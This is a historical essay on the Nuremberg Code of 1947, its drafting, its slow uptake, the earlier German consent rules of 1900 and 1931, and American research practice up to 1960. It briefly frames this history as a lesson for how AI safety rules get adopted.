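# The delayed adoption of the Nuremberg Code and what it suggests about AI safety rules

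## The Doctors' Trial and the ten principles

The Nuremberg Code is a list of ten principles for medical experiments on human beings. Three American judges issued it in Nuremberg, Germany, on 19 August 1947, as part of their judgment on twenty-three doctors and officials of the Nazi state. Its first and best-known principle is that nobody may become an experimental subject without freely agreeing to it and knowing the risks. Writers on research ethics now treat the Code as a founding document of their field, but for most of two decades medical researchers carried on much as before. United States law did not require consent and committee review across federally funded research until 1974.

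The Code's delayed adoption is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI companies and legislatures are now writing safety rules, some of them in response to early incidents. Many of these rules are backed only by a company's promise. If the Code is a fair guide, they may go unused until a later scandal forces people to adopt them. Judging whether it is a fair guide requires knowing what the judges wrote and why.

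### The trial and its verdicts

The Doctors' Trial, officially *United States v. Karl Brandt et al.*, opened on 9 December 1946. It was the first of twelve trials that the United States held alone, after the four main Allied powers had finished trying Germany's surviving leaders in the same courtroom. Walter Beals, Harold Sebring and Johnson Crawford, all judges from American state courts, heard the case. Of the 23 defendants, twenty were physicians and three were administrators.

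The prosecution charged the defendants with twelve kinds of experiment, most of them on concentration-camp prisoners. Military Tribunal I's *Judgment* gives the charges in full. At Dachau, experimenters shut prisoners in a low-pressure chamber that simulated altitudes of up to 68,000 feet, and kept others in ice water for up to three hours. At Ravensbrück, they cut prisoners, infected the wounds, and forced wood shavings and ground glass into them to test a drug against battlefield infections. At Buchenwald, they gave healthy inmates typhus just to keep the microbe alive, and more than 90 percent of them died. The indictment also covered the murder of 112 Jews for a skeleton collection and the killing of disabled and mentally ill people under the so-called euthanasia programme.

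After 139 days of hearings and 85 witnesses, the judges acquitted seven defendants and sentenced seven to death, five to life in prison and four to terms of ten to twenty years. The hangings took place in June 1948. All nine prison sentences were later reduced on appeal, according to *The Doctors’ Trial*, a short history by Washington Courts, the court system in which Beals served.

Some accounts give fifteen convictions and others sixteen, depending on whether they count Helmut Poppendick, a senior SS physician. In Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 1*, the judges find a "strong suspicion" that Poppendick was involved in experiments but no proof beyond reasonable doubt. They convicted him only of belonging to the SS, which the earlier Allied court had declared a criminal organisation, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM)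 reproduces all sixteen sentences in full. The other fifteen people were found guilty of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*, mistakenly says all sixteen were convicted of these graver crimes.

### The principles in plain words

Before turning to the individual defendants, Sebring read out a passage headed "Permissible Medical Experiments". It runs to about 500 words in a judgment of more than 50,000. In plain words, the ten principles are these:

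1. "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must be legally able to consent, free of force, deceit and pressure, and well enough informed to make a real decision. That includes knowing the purpose, length and method of the experiment and the harm that might come of it. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment has a personal duty to check the consent and cannot pass that duty to someone else.
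2. The experiment must promise results that benefit society and that no other method could supply.
3. It must build on animal experiments and on knowledge of the disease, so that the expected results justify it.
4. The researchers must avoid all unnecessary suffering and injury, physical or mental.
5. Nobody may run an experiment with reason to believe that it will kill or disable, except perhaps where the doctors also serve as subjects.
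6. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.
7. Preparations and facilities must protect the subject against even remote chances of injury, disability or death.
8. Only scientifically qualified people may conduct the experiment, and they must use the highest skill and care throughout.
9. The subject may end the experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which going on seems impossible.
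10. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage if going on is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

Eight of the ten principles bind the researcher. The first and ninth give power to the subject, and Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, considers these two the Code's main advance on the Hippocratic tradition, in which patients trusted the doctor to decide for them. The ninth is narrower than later descriptions of it as a "right to withdraw" suggest. It lets subjects leave when they have reached a point of exhaustion or distress, which they alone judge, but it gives no clear right to leave to someone who has merely changed their mind.

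The ten principles don't distinguish between therapeutic and non-therapeutic research, a distinction that doctors cared about. Therapeutic research may benefit the person it is done on, as when a physician tries a new drug on a sick patient, while non-therapeutic research is not meant to, as when a researcher infects a healthy volunteer. The camp experiments were non-therapeutic, and the judges wrote throughout of "the experiment" and its "subject", never of a patient. A physician testing a treatment on patients could therefore conclude either that the principles applied in full or that they didn't cover this kind of research.

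A later Nuremberg tribunal made the second reading easier. The defendants were managers of the chemical company IG Farben, whose drugs SS doctors had tried on prisoners, and the case depended heavily on the German word *Versuch* in the doctors' reports. The prosecution translated it as "experiment". The defence translated it as "test" and argued that testing new drugs on the sick with reasonable precautions was proper. The judges acquitted on this charge, holding only that the evidence allowed an innocent reading and that the defendants were entitled to it. Weindling (2015), in *The Nuremberg Trials and Their Legacy for the Rights of Patients*, therefore goes too far in saying that the ruling "effectively reversed" the guidelines of the Doctors' Trial. But the judges did leave the distinction between a test and an experiment in place, and nobody at Nuremberg said which of the two ordinary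 hospital research was.

### Why the judges wrote general rules

The prosecution framed much of its case as murder, which a court can judge without a theory of medical research. The defence lawyers made such a theory hard to avoid. They argued that no international law, or even informal statement, separated legal experiments from illegal ones, and that the defendants had done little that American and German researchers had not done before.

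On 27 January 1947, Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and medical historian, testified as the prosecution's first ethics witness. The prosecution had called him to condemn experiments without consent, but defence lawyers asked him about American wartime experiments in which researchers gave prisoners malaria. Leibbrand answered that these were wrong too, because a prisoner is in a forced situation and cannot volunteer. In Shuster's account, this condemnation of the prosecuting country's own research obliged the prosecution to define the conditions under which risky experiments are permissible. Counsel for Siegfried Ruff, an aviation doctor whom the judges later acquitted, argued instead that experiments on volunteers are generally permissible and that a prisoner can be a volunteer, according to the plea in the Harvard Law School Library record.

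During the trial, Leo Alexander, an American neurologist who advised the prosecution, noted that the defence was trying to bring in a mass of literature on experiments in other countries, and that the tribunal had promised to settle the question at the end of the case. *Medical Ethics in the 70 Years after the Nuremberg Code* (Czech, Druml and Weindling, 2018) prints that note alongside a recollection by Andrew Ivy, the physiologist who became the prosecution's main medical expert. Ivy wrote in 1964 that he and the judges had been determined to get something preventive out of the trial. Alexander's note is better evidence of the judges' intentions, because he wrote it during the trial and Ivy had an interest in claiming credit.

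In the reappraisal *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial*, Katz (1996), a legal scholar and physician, concludes from the Code's wording that the judges meant their rules to apply to all human experimentation, including in ordinary medical institutions. The ten principles do not mention camps, war or Germany, so Katz's reading is hard to dispute.

The judges introduced the principles with the words "All agree". They relied largely on Ivy, who testified in June 1947 that American researchers already worked by such rules. When Sebring asked how the rules compared with those of the medical profession in the rest of the civilised world, Ivy replied, "They are identical, according to my information." Under cross-examination he conceded that no such rules had existed in print in America before December 1946. Historians have since shown that part of his evidence about prison research was misleading.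 Germany did have older written rules, and Ghooi (2011) argues in *The Nuremberg Code* that six of the ten principles derive from guidelines issued there in 1931.

The claim of universal agreement served a legal purpose, because it is unfair to punish people under a standard invented after they acted. But American researchers who learned from the judgment that decent doctors already followed these rules had no reason to change their own practice.

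### What Ivy, Alexander and the judges each contributed

The American Medical Association (AMA) nominated Ivy in May 1946 to advise the prosecutors. By 1 August he had presented an outline of rules at a meeting on medical war crimes in Paris, four months before the trial opened. John Thompson, an Allied intelligence officer who had met survivors at Bergen-Belsen, had convened the meeting. Shuster writes that the ten principles grew out of the trial itself. Weindling objects that this leaves out the preparatory work and the survivors who prompted it, among them prisoner doctors freed from Auschwitz, who in March 1945 called for the prosecution of the experimenters. Both the doctors' call and Ivy's outline came before the trial, which favours Weindling's account.

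Ivy expanded the outline into a 22-page report in September 1946 and gave it to both the AMA and the prosecutors. Alexander wrote a memorandum of his own in December and a fuller one, with six conditions, on 15 April 1947. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a US government panel that reported in 1995, compared Ivy's rules with the final text in ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial*. Together with the passages from Alexander that Weindling and Shuster quote, the comparison gives a fairly clear division:

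| Idea | Where it came from | What the judges did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects must be volunteers who know the hazards | Ivy | Kept it in principle 1 |
| Consent must be legally valid, free of duress and based on real understanding | Alexander | Kept it in principle 1 |
| Useful results, prior animal work, no needless suffering, no expected deaths, qualified staff | Ivy | Kept it, almost word for word, in principles 2 to 5 and 8 |
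| Risk in proportion to humanitarian importance | Alexander | Kept it in principle 6 |
| Accident insurance for subjects, where possible | Ivy | Left it out |
| Consent of a relative or guardian for mentally ill patients, and of the patient too where possible | Alexander | Left it out |
| The subject's power to end the experiment | The judges | Added it as principle 9 |

Principles 7 and 10, on safe facilities and the scientist's duty to stop an experiment, have no close match in these drafts, and the judges may also have written them.

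Shuster's view is that the judges drew on both Ivy and Alexander and then went further. This fits the Code's wording better than Weindling's view that they preferred Ivy's "voluntary consent" to Alexander's more demanding "enlightened consent". The label is Ivy's, but the explanation beneath it closely follows Alexander in requiring legal capacity, absence of duress and an "enlightened decision". The judges went further than their own expert, Ivy, on the subject's power to stop. Ivy had let sailors drop out of his seawater experiments, but he told the court that a right to withdraw might not always exist, for instance once a researcher had infected someone with malaria.

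Nobody knows why Alexander's clause on mentally ill patients disappeared. Gaw (2016) points out in *Never again* that no surviving papers show the judges' reasoning as they drafted. For the same reason, nobody can say which judge wrote the principles, though Telford Taylor, the chief prosecutor, believed it was Sebring. The judges may never have read Ivy's report. They could have taken its substance from his testimony, Alexander's memorandum or the prosecution's closing speech, which followed the report closely.

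Ivy's report also had a less noticed result. On 11 December 1946, two days after the trial opened, the AMA's House of Delegates approved three requirements for experiments on people: the voluntary consent of the subject, prior investigation of the dangers through animal experiments, and proper medical protection and management. It condemned experiments of any other kind. The AMA had shortened Ivy's rules considerably and dropped his statement that volunteers must first hear of the hazards, so a doctor could meet the first requirement as written with a subject who had agreed to something they did not understand.

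About 70 percent of American physicians, some 127,000 people, belonged to the AMA and received the journal that carried the new requirements. The requirements appeared in small type among the miscellaneous business in the meeting's minutes. ACHRE judges that only an unusually diligent member, or one with a special interest in ethics, would have found them.

### Legal standing and gaps

The ten principles are part of a judgment by an American military court, and their legal force was doubtful from the start. Right after reading them, the judges said that the court was concerned only with requirements that were legal in nature or close to it, according to the transcript at Harvard Law School Library, but they did not say which of the ten those were. They found that the experimenters had broken the principles far more often than they had kept them, and that the subjects had not consented in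 any instance on record. But the judges did not cite the principles when they came to the individual defendants, as Washington Courts notes. They used the list to describe what was wrong with the experiments and convicted under the existing law of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Fifty years later, Shuster found that no nation had adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association had adopted all of it as ethics.

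The Code also lacks most of what a rule needs to work in practice. The judges assigned no body to enforce it. It doesn't require anyone to approve a study before it begins, or require researchers to report colleagues who break the rules. Compliance depends on the conscience of the investigator, who also has the most to gain from going ahead.

Young children and some people with severe mental illness have no legal capacity to give the consent that the first principle requires. Read literally, the Code forbids all research on them, including research into childhood disease. Few doctors could accept that, and a rule that seems unworkable in one area is easier to set aside in others. Alexander's clause would have solved part of the problem, but it did not cover children, and no one seems to have proposed a clause that did.

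### The name

The judges headed their 1947 list "Permissible Medical Experiments", and nobody yet called it the Nuremberg Code. Weindling has argued that the familiar name came only in the 1960s, when people who wanted to regulate research needed a founding text. He dates it variously to the early and middle years of the decade, and his most exact date for its first use is 1963. That looks slightly late, because administrators at Harvard Medical School were using the name in 1961 or 1962, when they objected to consent rules in the Army's research contracts. This small correction does not affect his main point, that for about fourteen years a doctor who had heard of the principles had no common name by which to look them up or cite them against a colleague.

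### Five steps of uptake

Gaw writes that the medical profession "largely ignored" the Code for twenty years, and many others say the same. The phrase combines several things that can happen separately. A rule's uptake, or how far it has taken hold, has five steps: people in the field know of the rule, their leading bodies endorse it, someone with authority over them adopts it as binding, practitioners follow it, and someone enforces it by penalizing violations. A dormant rule is one that has been published, or that a profession has endorsed, but that does not govern practice.

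The trial was well publicized, so the usual story is mostly wrong about the first step. Journalists and medical observers attended, and *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*, a study of an American consent case, notes that the news was widely reported in the United States. Books containing the principles soon appeared in English, German and French. It is less clear how many working doctors read them. The German book had a print run of 10,000 copies, but Weindling thinks hostile senior clinicians kept most of them from circulating. Czech and colleagues report that the official journal of the Austrian medical profession did not mention the trial in 1946 or 1947, although one of the defendants was a Viennese physician.

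The American Medical Association approved three of the ideas in the Code eight months before the judgment, but did not go on to endorse all ten principles. No country made the Code law. In 1953 the Pentagon made the ten principles binding on some of its own research, but it kept the order secret.

The strongest case that the Code was neglected concerns whether researchers followed it. Gaw cites the catalogues of unethical studies published by two physicians, Henry Beecher in America in 1966 and Maurice Pappworth in Britain in 1967. Gaw thinks their scale would support the view that the Code had had no effect. The catalogues prove that respected researchers often broke the first principle in published studies, but not how many others followed it or whether those who did had heard of Nuremberg.

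The Code had no enforcement mechanism, so a researcher who broke all ten principles in an American hospital in 1950 might have faced a lawsuit from an injured patient, but no penalty under the Code itself.

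## German consent rules of 1900 and 1931

German authorities responded to medical scandals by writing consent rules in 1900 and again in 1931, before the Nuremberg judges did the same. The 1931 guidelines covered more than the Nuremberg Code, and no government had withdrawn them when the camp experiments began.

### The Neisser affair

In 1892 Albert Neisser, a professor of dermatology in the Prussian city of Breslau, was looking for a vaccine against syphilis. He injected blood serum from people with the disease into eight women and girls who were in hospital for other conditions. Doctors then believed that serum without cells could not infect anyone. *Case Neisser* (2014) traces the experiment to Colles's law, a mistaken theory about immunity to syphilis between a mother and her unborn child. Four of the eight, all prostitutes, later developed syphilis, and nobody could establish whether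 they had caught it from the serum or from clients. Dingwall and Rozelle (2011), in *The Ethical Governance of German Physicians, 1890-1939*, count nine subjects, but the more detailed German accounts give eight.

Neisser had neither told the women about the experiment nor asked for their consent. Reuland (2004) quotes his later explanation in *Die Diskussion über Menschenversuche bis 1918*. Neisser wrote that he attached no moral weight to consent and could easily have got it as a formality, because friendly persuasion will get laypeople to agree to something as harmless as an injection. Reuland thinks he acted in good conscience, since hardly any researcher asked for consent at the time. A statement by one of Neisser's assistants makes that harder to believe. Moll and Krischel (2023) reprint it in *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931*.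 The assistant said that the staff left alone any patient who expressly refused, but that Neisser knew very well they would have got nowhere by telling the whole truth.

Neisser published the experiment in 1898, so any dermatologist could read about it. The scandal began only on 20 January 1899, when the Munich newspaper *Münchener Freie Presse* reported it after receiving an anonymous letter. Its editor, Ludwig Quidde, was a historian and an opponent of animal experiments who had been running a series on poor people in hospitals. In the Prussian parliament, a conservative deputy falsely claimed that Neisser had experimented only on children, and the right-wing press attacked him as a Jew. Most of Neisser's colleagues defended him. The Berlin psychiatrist Albert Moll did not, but he thought it unjust to single out one man for what hospitals did regularly. Moll had collected some 600 non-therapeutic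 experiments from the medical literature.

On 29 December 1900 a disciplinary court for civil servants reprimanded and fined Neisser for failing to obtain consent from the women or their legal representatives. The fine was 300 marks, plus 1,245 marks in costs. He became a full professor seven years later.

### The directive of 1900

On the day of the verdict, the Prussian minister responsible for medicine sent the heads of clinics and hospitals a directive on interventions for any purpose other than diagnosis, treatment or immunisation. Doctors could not carry these out on minors or on people without full legal capacity. They needed clear consent from other subjects, given after a proper explanation of the possible harm. Only the head of the clinic could perform or authorise such an intervention, and the patient's file had to show that the conditions had been met.

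Parts of the directive had precedents. In 1891, according to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*, the Prussian interior ministry responded to public anger over tuberculin, Robert Koch's tuberculosis remedy, by forbidding its use on prisoners against their will. In 1894 Germany's highest court ruled that medical interventions needed the patient's consent, but it did not require doctors to explain the risks. The directive added that duty for non-therapeutic research.

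The exemption for immunisation was a serious flaw because Neisser had been testing a vaccine, so a doctor who repeated his experiment could have claimed that the directive did not apply. Albert Moll criticised the exemption in 1902. He also doubted that hospital patients, in awe of the professor in charge, could refuse freely. The minister had left enforcement to these professors, who often ran the experiments themselves.

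According to Reuland, eight other German states, among them Bavaria, Saxony and Hamburg, issued the same or nearly the same rules between 1901 and 1903. Dingwall and Rozelle believe that the other states did not adopt the directive, but Reuland gives dates and so is more reliable on this point. The wider adoption changed little. A commission that was supposed to monitor published research considered six cases, found them all harmless and stopped work in 1913. Paul Ehrlich had his syphilis drug arsphenamine tested on several hundred patients without their consent, and in 1912 the tuberculosis researcher Friedrich Franz Friedmann had 53 orphans vaccinated without asking their guardians. By 1924 Ludwig Ebermayer, Germany's chief public prosecutor, did not know the directive's original text and could only paraphrase it.

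By then the directive was dormant. Reuland explains this partly by the fact that politicians had imposed it on doctors who saw it as a threat to research, and partly by its lack of any penalty. The lack of a penalty would also explain why lawyers forgot it.

### Lübeck and the guidelines of 1931

Criticism revived in the 1920s. Newspapers and members of the national parliament, the Reichstag, accused doctors of experimenting on the poor and on children in hospitals. Julius Moses, a Berlin doctor and Social Democratic deputy, led much of the campaign. The complaints had some basis. Reuland's *Menschenversuche in der Weimarer Republik*, a study of experiments in those years, finds that researchers often lacked consent and deliberately kept some subjects uninformed.

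On 14 March 1930 the Reich Health Council, which advised the government, met to discuss when doctors might experiment on people. The Berlin chamber of physicians had proposed an official body to regulate such research. Friedrich Müller, one of the two main speakers, rejected the idea, arguing that it would stifle research and hold German medicine back in international competition. Alfons Stauder, the other main speaker, concluded that the doctor's conscience, not the law, should set the limits.

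The worst disaster of the period came in the same year, when doctors in Lübeck were introducing BCG, a live vaccine against tuberculosis. Their laboratory had not kept the vaccine properly apart from cultures of the dangerous bacterium, and nobody had tested the finished vaccine on animals. Moll and Krischel, who wrongly date the disaster to 1931, count 77 deaths, mostly of children. They treat Lübeck as part of the background to the new rules, but Dingwall and Rozelle trace the March meeting to the wider press debate. Lübeck probably added pressure to a reform that had other causes.

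The interior ministry issued the guidelines on 28 February 1931. The English text, *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation*, has fourteen points and separates "innovative therapy", meaning a new and insufficiently tested treatment given to help a particular patient, from "scientific experimentation", which has no such purpose. Both required consent after the doctor had given the relevant information, prior animal testing where possible, and a comparison of likely harms and benefits. In an emergency, a doctor could give innovative therapy, but not experiment, without consent if there was no way to obtain it in time.

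Covering treatment was the most important advance on the Code, which left doctors free to argue that it did not concern new treatments for the sick. The German guidelines ruled that argument out, because the consent requirement applied whichever name a doctor gave his work. The two texts also differ in other ways:

| Matter | Guidelines of 1931 | Nuremberg Code |
|---|---|---|
| People who cannot consent for themselves | A legal representative may consent | No provision |
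| Children | Special care with new treatments; no experiment that endangers anyone under 18 | No provision |
| Dying patients | No experiments | No provision |
| Poverty | Doctors may not exploit social hardship | Covered only by the general ban on pressure |
| Records | A written report, including proof of consent | No provision |
| What the subject must hear | "Relevant information" | Purpose, length, method, risks and effects on health |
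| Stopping an experiment | No provision | The subject may stop it, and the scientist must be ready to |

The Code is stronger on the last two matters. Moll and Krischel point out that the German phrase for "relevant information" means instruction suited to the purpose, which left the doctor to decide how much the patient needed to know. Neither the guidelines nor the Code required prior review by a committee.

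### Were the guidelines law?

Historians disagree about whether the guidelines were legally binding. Hans-Martin Sass, who translated them into English, calls them binding law until 1945. Norman Howard-Jones first held that they were valid until then, but later described them as recommendations without legal force. Dingwall and Rozelle, who report both views, suggest that the guidelines applied through employment contracts. Doctors in institutions under the Health Council had to sign a commitment to the guidelines when they took up a post, so their employer would have dealt with any breach. In the volume edited by Czech and colleagues, Volker Roelcke argues that the guidelines created no new law but spelled out what existing law required of a careful doctor.

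Dingwall and Rozelle's reading is compatible with Roelcke's, and together they fit the evidence best. The ministry had issued the guidelines as a circular, not a statute, and attached no penalties. But most German legal scholars had long held that treating someone without consent was assault under the criminal code, so a doctor who ignored the guidelines could already be breaking the law.

The guidelines stayed in force after Hitler took power in 1933. Dingwall and Rozelle find no sign that anyone withdrew them. Ghooi says they remained in force until 1948, and Roelcke says until the early 1960s. Roelcke's date has good support in letters from 1949 between Heinrich Hörlein, the former head of drug research at IG Farben, and Paul Martini, a leading professor of medicine. Hörlein, one of the managers acquitted in the IG Farben trial, wrote that the court had fortunately not known of the guidelines,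 or his position would have been harder. Martini replied that the consent clause was a trap that contradicted the way researchers now worked. He wanted it changed, but advised waiting because the Nazi crimes had left people too sensitive on the subject.

### Why the guidelines protected no one in the camps

Doctors could have known about the guidelines, because a journal for practising physicians, *Z. ärztl. Fortbildung (1931)*, printed them among its official notices on 1 May 1931. Dingwall and Rozelle blame the guidelines' failure on the culture of the profession. Since the First World War, many German doctors had come to put the nation's health above the individual patient's, and some regarded disabled and incurably ill people as a burden. Moses warned in 1932 that doctors in a Nazi state would become executioners, and he died in the Theresienstadt concentration camp in 1942.

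The culture of the profession only partly explains why so few doctors objected to the experiments. If the guidelines worked through employers, someone in authority had to want them obeyed. The SS held authority in the camps, and SS leader Heinrich Himmler's personal secretary helped to arrange experiments. The prisoners could not complain to a court, a newspaper or a member of parliament. Neisser's patients had no more say in what he did to them, but a newspaper could report it, deputies could denounce it and a court could punish him.

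The state overrode the 1931 guidelines by denying camp prisoners any rights at all, so wider publicity or a clearer text would not have saved anyone. The camps are therefore weak evidence on whether professionals follow a published rule in a country with working courts and a free press. The 1900 directive is much better evidence, because it failed in peacetime, in ordinary hospitals, under a government that could have enforced it.

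The 1931 guidelines were issued less than two years before the Nazis took power, which was too little time to judge their effect. Dingwall and Rozelle conclude that the guidelines also failed to change doctors' behaviour, but concede that their evidence is thin. The clearest signs that the guidelines were dormant date from after the war. Martini knew the rule, believed it applied and described research that broke it. Roelcke reports that in a mid-1950s survey of paediatrics professors, an overwhelming majority considered the guidelines a hindrance and wanted them revised.

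### Did the judges copy the guidelines?

Ghooi traces six of the Code's ten principles to the 1931 guidelines and accuses the Code's writers of plagiarism for never crediting them. He adds that the prosecutors seemed not to know about the guidelines, and that Ivy may have committed perjury by testifying that no written rules existed in the United States or elsewhere before December 1946.

The trial record contradicts the last two claims. ACHRE's *Nuremburg and Research with Patients* quotes Ivy telling the prosecutor Alexander Hardy from the witness stand that a German decree of 1931 contained all the principles that the American Medical Association had approved. Ivy raised the decree again a few minutes later. Hardy did not follow up either time, though the decree would have helped to answer the defence's claim that no such rules existed. ACHRE could not find out why. The prosecutors may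 not have wanted to draw attention to how few written rules American medicine had.

The charge of copying is also weak. Ivy's Paris outline already contained most of the ideas that Ghooi traces to 1931, and according to ACHRE he saw the German rules only after finishing his longer report in the autumn of 1946. Some of Ghooi's other matches are loose. For example, he pairs the Code's requirement that researchers be scientifically qualified with a German clause that gave the hospital's chief physician control over new treatments.

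The judges heard about the guidelines from Ivy in June 1947, two months before the judgment, and Alexander, who had trained in Vienna, could have read them in German. Either the judges or Alexander could have borrowed from them. But anyone copying the guidelines would have had to leave out nearly everything distinctive in them: the rules on treatment, children, dying patients and poverty, and the consent of a legal representative. ACHRE notes that nobody at the trial was accused of exploiting hospital patients, so the judges did not need to decide what a doctor owed to a patient receiving a new treatment.

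Ghooi's complaint that the judges gave the guidelines no credit is better supported. Citing them would have strengthened the judges' claim of universal agreement, because Germany had published the rules two years before Hitler came to power and had never repealed them.

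## American hospitals and prisons after the trial, 1947 to 1960

Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, reports that most commentators think the Code had no perceptible effect on ordinary research in American hospitals in the years after the trial, even though American judges wrote it with the help of American experts. No American court cited it until 1973.

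Medical research was expanding quickly in those years. Lederer writes in *The Cold War and Beyond* that before 1940, experiments on people in the United States involved few researchers and few subjects. During the war, a federal Committee on Medical Research gave more than $24 million to 137 institutions, and research money remained plentiful afterwards. As a result, many more doctors were experimenting on people by the 1950s, and hardly any treated the Code as a rule for their own work.

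### What researchers remembered

Much of the evidence about these doctors' attitudes comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), the panel that compared Ivy's rules with the final text of the Code. President Bill Clinton set it up in 1994 to investigate radiation experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974, and it looked into an estimated 4,000 studies in 18 months. The committee had to decide how far it could blame researchers for breaking rules they might never have accepted, so its staff interviewed prominent researchers and research administrators who had worked in the decades after the war about what doctors believed at the time.

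In their first findings, presented on 19 January 1995, the staff reported that most interviewees had known about the Nazi experiments and the trial but had not thought the Code called for any change in American research (Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, *Public Meeting*, transcript, 1995). One said in effect that the defendants were murderers and American researchers were not. Another thought the Code only summed up what he and his colleagues already did. Others had paid it no attention, though one said he had been highly aware of it and had discussed it at length with colleagues.

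A committee member asked whether the interviewees realised how arrogant some of these answers sounded. Gail Javitt, a staff member, replied that those who had missed the point in the 1940s generally still missed it, though a few now thought they should have paid more attention. Lederer, a historian of medicine on the committee, thought the researchers had seen no need for a special code because they assumed their work was ethical, not because they were arrogant.

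Few interviewees had vivid memories of the trial. Lederer names one exception, Herbert Abrams, a radiologist who was finishing his training at Montefiore Hospital in the Bronx during the trial. Abrams recalled extensive press coverage and said that the trial "affected the thinking of everyone who was involved in clinical investigation". Montefiore was a traditionally Jewish hospital whose staff included a number of Jewish doctors who had fled Germany. Abrams may well have been right about his own colleagues, but doctors at most other American hospitals had less reason to follow the trial.

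The interviews have obvious weaknesses as evidence. The staff chose people they thought well placed to remember, worked in a great hurry and asked about events from almost fifty years earlier. But by 1995 the Code was widely revered, so a distinguished researcher had good reason to remember having respected it. The many who admitted they had been indifferent to it are therefore more believable than the few who said they had paid it close attention.

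The American press covered the trial, so ignorance of it does not explain the indifference. The guilty verdicts made the front page of the *New York Times*, and magazines and newspapers ran stories about the 74 young Polish women whom doctors had used in experiments at Ravensbrück. A doctor could have read this coverage without learning that the judgment contained rules for research, but the interviewees mostly explained their indifference by saying that the rules had nothing to do with them.

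### A code for barbarians

Moreno, who worked on the committee's staff, lists four reasons why American doctors thought the Code irrelevant to their own work. The Nazi crimes seemed so extreme that they were a separate case. The concentration camps were far crueller than even an ordinary prison and were unlike any normal research setting. Doctors believed that the Hippocratic tradition, with its duty to act for the patient's good, already gave them adequate ethical guidance. And the Code's absolute requirement that subjects themselves consent appeared to rule out research on children.

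Others have put the first two reasons more sharply. The historian David Rothman, whom Moreno quotes, wrote that Americans saw the defendants as "Nazis first and last", so that no code drawn up in response to them could matter in the United States. Jay Katz, also a member of the committee, described the profession's view of the Code as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". Katz himself read the Code as covering ordinary medical institutions too.

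The war made it even easier to set the Code aside. MIT Technology Review's *The Dilemmas of Experimenting on People* (1997) suggests that people may have blamed the camp experiments more on the policies of a government at war than on the choices of individual doctors. Researchers in peacetime hospitals, who served no such government, could feel that they would not be tempted to do the same.

All of these arguments rest on confusing the events that led to a rule with the situations the rule covers. American doctors had some encouragement to make this mistake, because Ivy had told the court that they already followed such rules, and the AMA had told its members much the same. According to ACHRE, when the chair of the AMA's Judicial Council presented Ivy's findings in December 1946, he said that the Nazi experiments violated standards already inherent in the association's ethical principles,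 which went back to 1847.

The appeal to Hippocratic ethics is weak for another reason. At the January 1995 meeting, Ruth Macklin, a committee member, pointed out that consent had no place in ancient Greek medicine and that Hippocrates had advised doctors to keep things from their patients. A doctor could follow that tradition faithfully and never ask a subject's permission. The tradition also gives little guidance on non-therapeutic research.

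Researchers cannot establish that a vaccine protects children, or find the right dose, without eventually testing it on them. MIT Technology Review says that doctors handled the problem of consent by asking parents, which was standard practice by the late 1950s, about two decades before federal rules required it.

The idea of letting someone consent on another person's behalf predated the Code. The German guidelines of 1931 had allowed a legal representative to consent, and some American researchers had asked parents before the war. The pathologist John Kolmer tested his experimental polio vaccine on himself, his two children and 23 other children whose parents had requested it or agreed in writing. Doctors had reason to call the Code badly drafted for omitting such a provision, but the omission did not justify failing to ask adults who were able to answer for themselves.

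Asking parents for consent also did little to protect children in institutions, whom researchers found convenient to study. During the war, doctors had tested dysentery and influenza vaccines on children in state homes, and in some cases then deliberately exposed them to the influenza virus. During the Cold War, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave more than seventy boys at the Fernald State School cereal containing radioactive iron and calcium. Lederer notes that many subjects of such studies, or their families, insist that they understood little about the research or its risks.

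The Code's association with Nazi crimes gave American doctors a convenient reason to dismiss it. But the medical profession had resisted consent rules before those crimes, which also suggests that the association was not the main obstacle. In 1916 AMA leaders considered a rule requiring the informed permission of subjects in human experiments. They decided against it because they believed that American researchers were of good enough character to do without one and that it would slow medical progress. German doctors had also neglected the 1900 directive, which followed a scandal involving a respected German professor.

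The AMA's three requirements of 1946 suggest that the Code's origin in a war crimes court was not the only obstacle to its adoption. The requirements came from the doctors' own association, yet researchers went on using hospital patients without their consent. This evidence is limited because the AMA printed the requirements where few members would have seen them.

### Healthy volunteers and hospital patients

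A rival explanation for the neglect of the Code is that it did not fit research on sick people. The victims in the camps never thought they were being treated, so the trial did not examine research on patients. When the defence argued that consent was not an established rule, Ivy could answer with examples of healthy volunteers. ACHRE points out that nobody required him to find well-organised non-therapeutic studies in which sick patients had clearly agreed to take part, which would have been harder.

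There was a tradition of consent for healthy volunteers. In Havana in 1900, the US Army doctor Walter Reed gave the subjects of his yellow fever experiments a written contract, available in English and Spanish, that set out the risks and benefits. In 1942, A. N. Richards, the head of the wartime Committee on Medical Research, advised that risky experiments should use only volunteers who had heard a full explanation and signed a statement. The statement was also meant to stop them from claiming damages later.

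Researchers broke with this tradition when it hindered their work. During the war the Naval Research Laboratory needed men for poison gas tests, and recruiters had instructions not to tell the men too much at first in case they refused. Ivy's evidence about healthy volunteers was therefore selective, but the custom he described did exist. The interviewee who thought the Code only summarized existing practice had worked with healthy subjects.

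In the 1940s, most doctors who studied patients did not seek consent for ordinary treatment. They regarded a patient's trust as the basis of good care, and many claimed a "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information. The AMA's Judicial Council did not specifically endorse informed consent in treatment until 1981. Surgery was a partial exception. Surgeons had used written consents since at least the 1910s and 1920s, largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some of the earliest consent forms for research were surgical forms that researchers had hastily altered.

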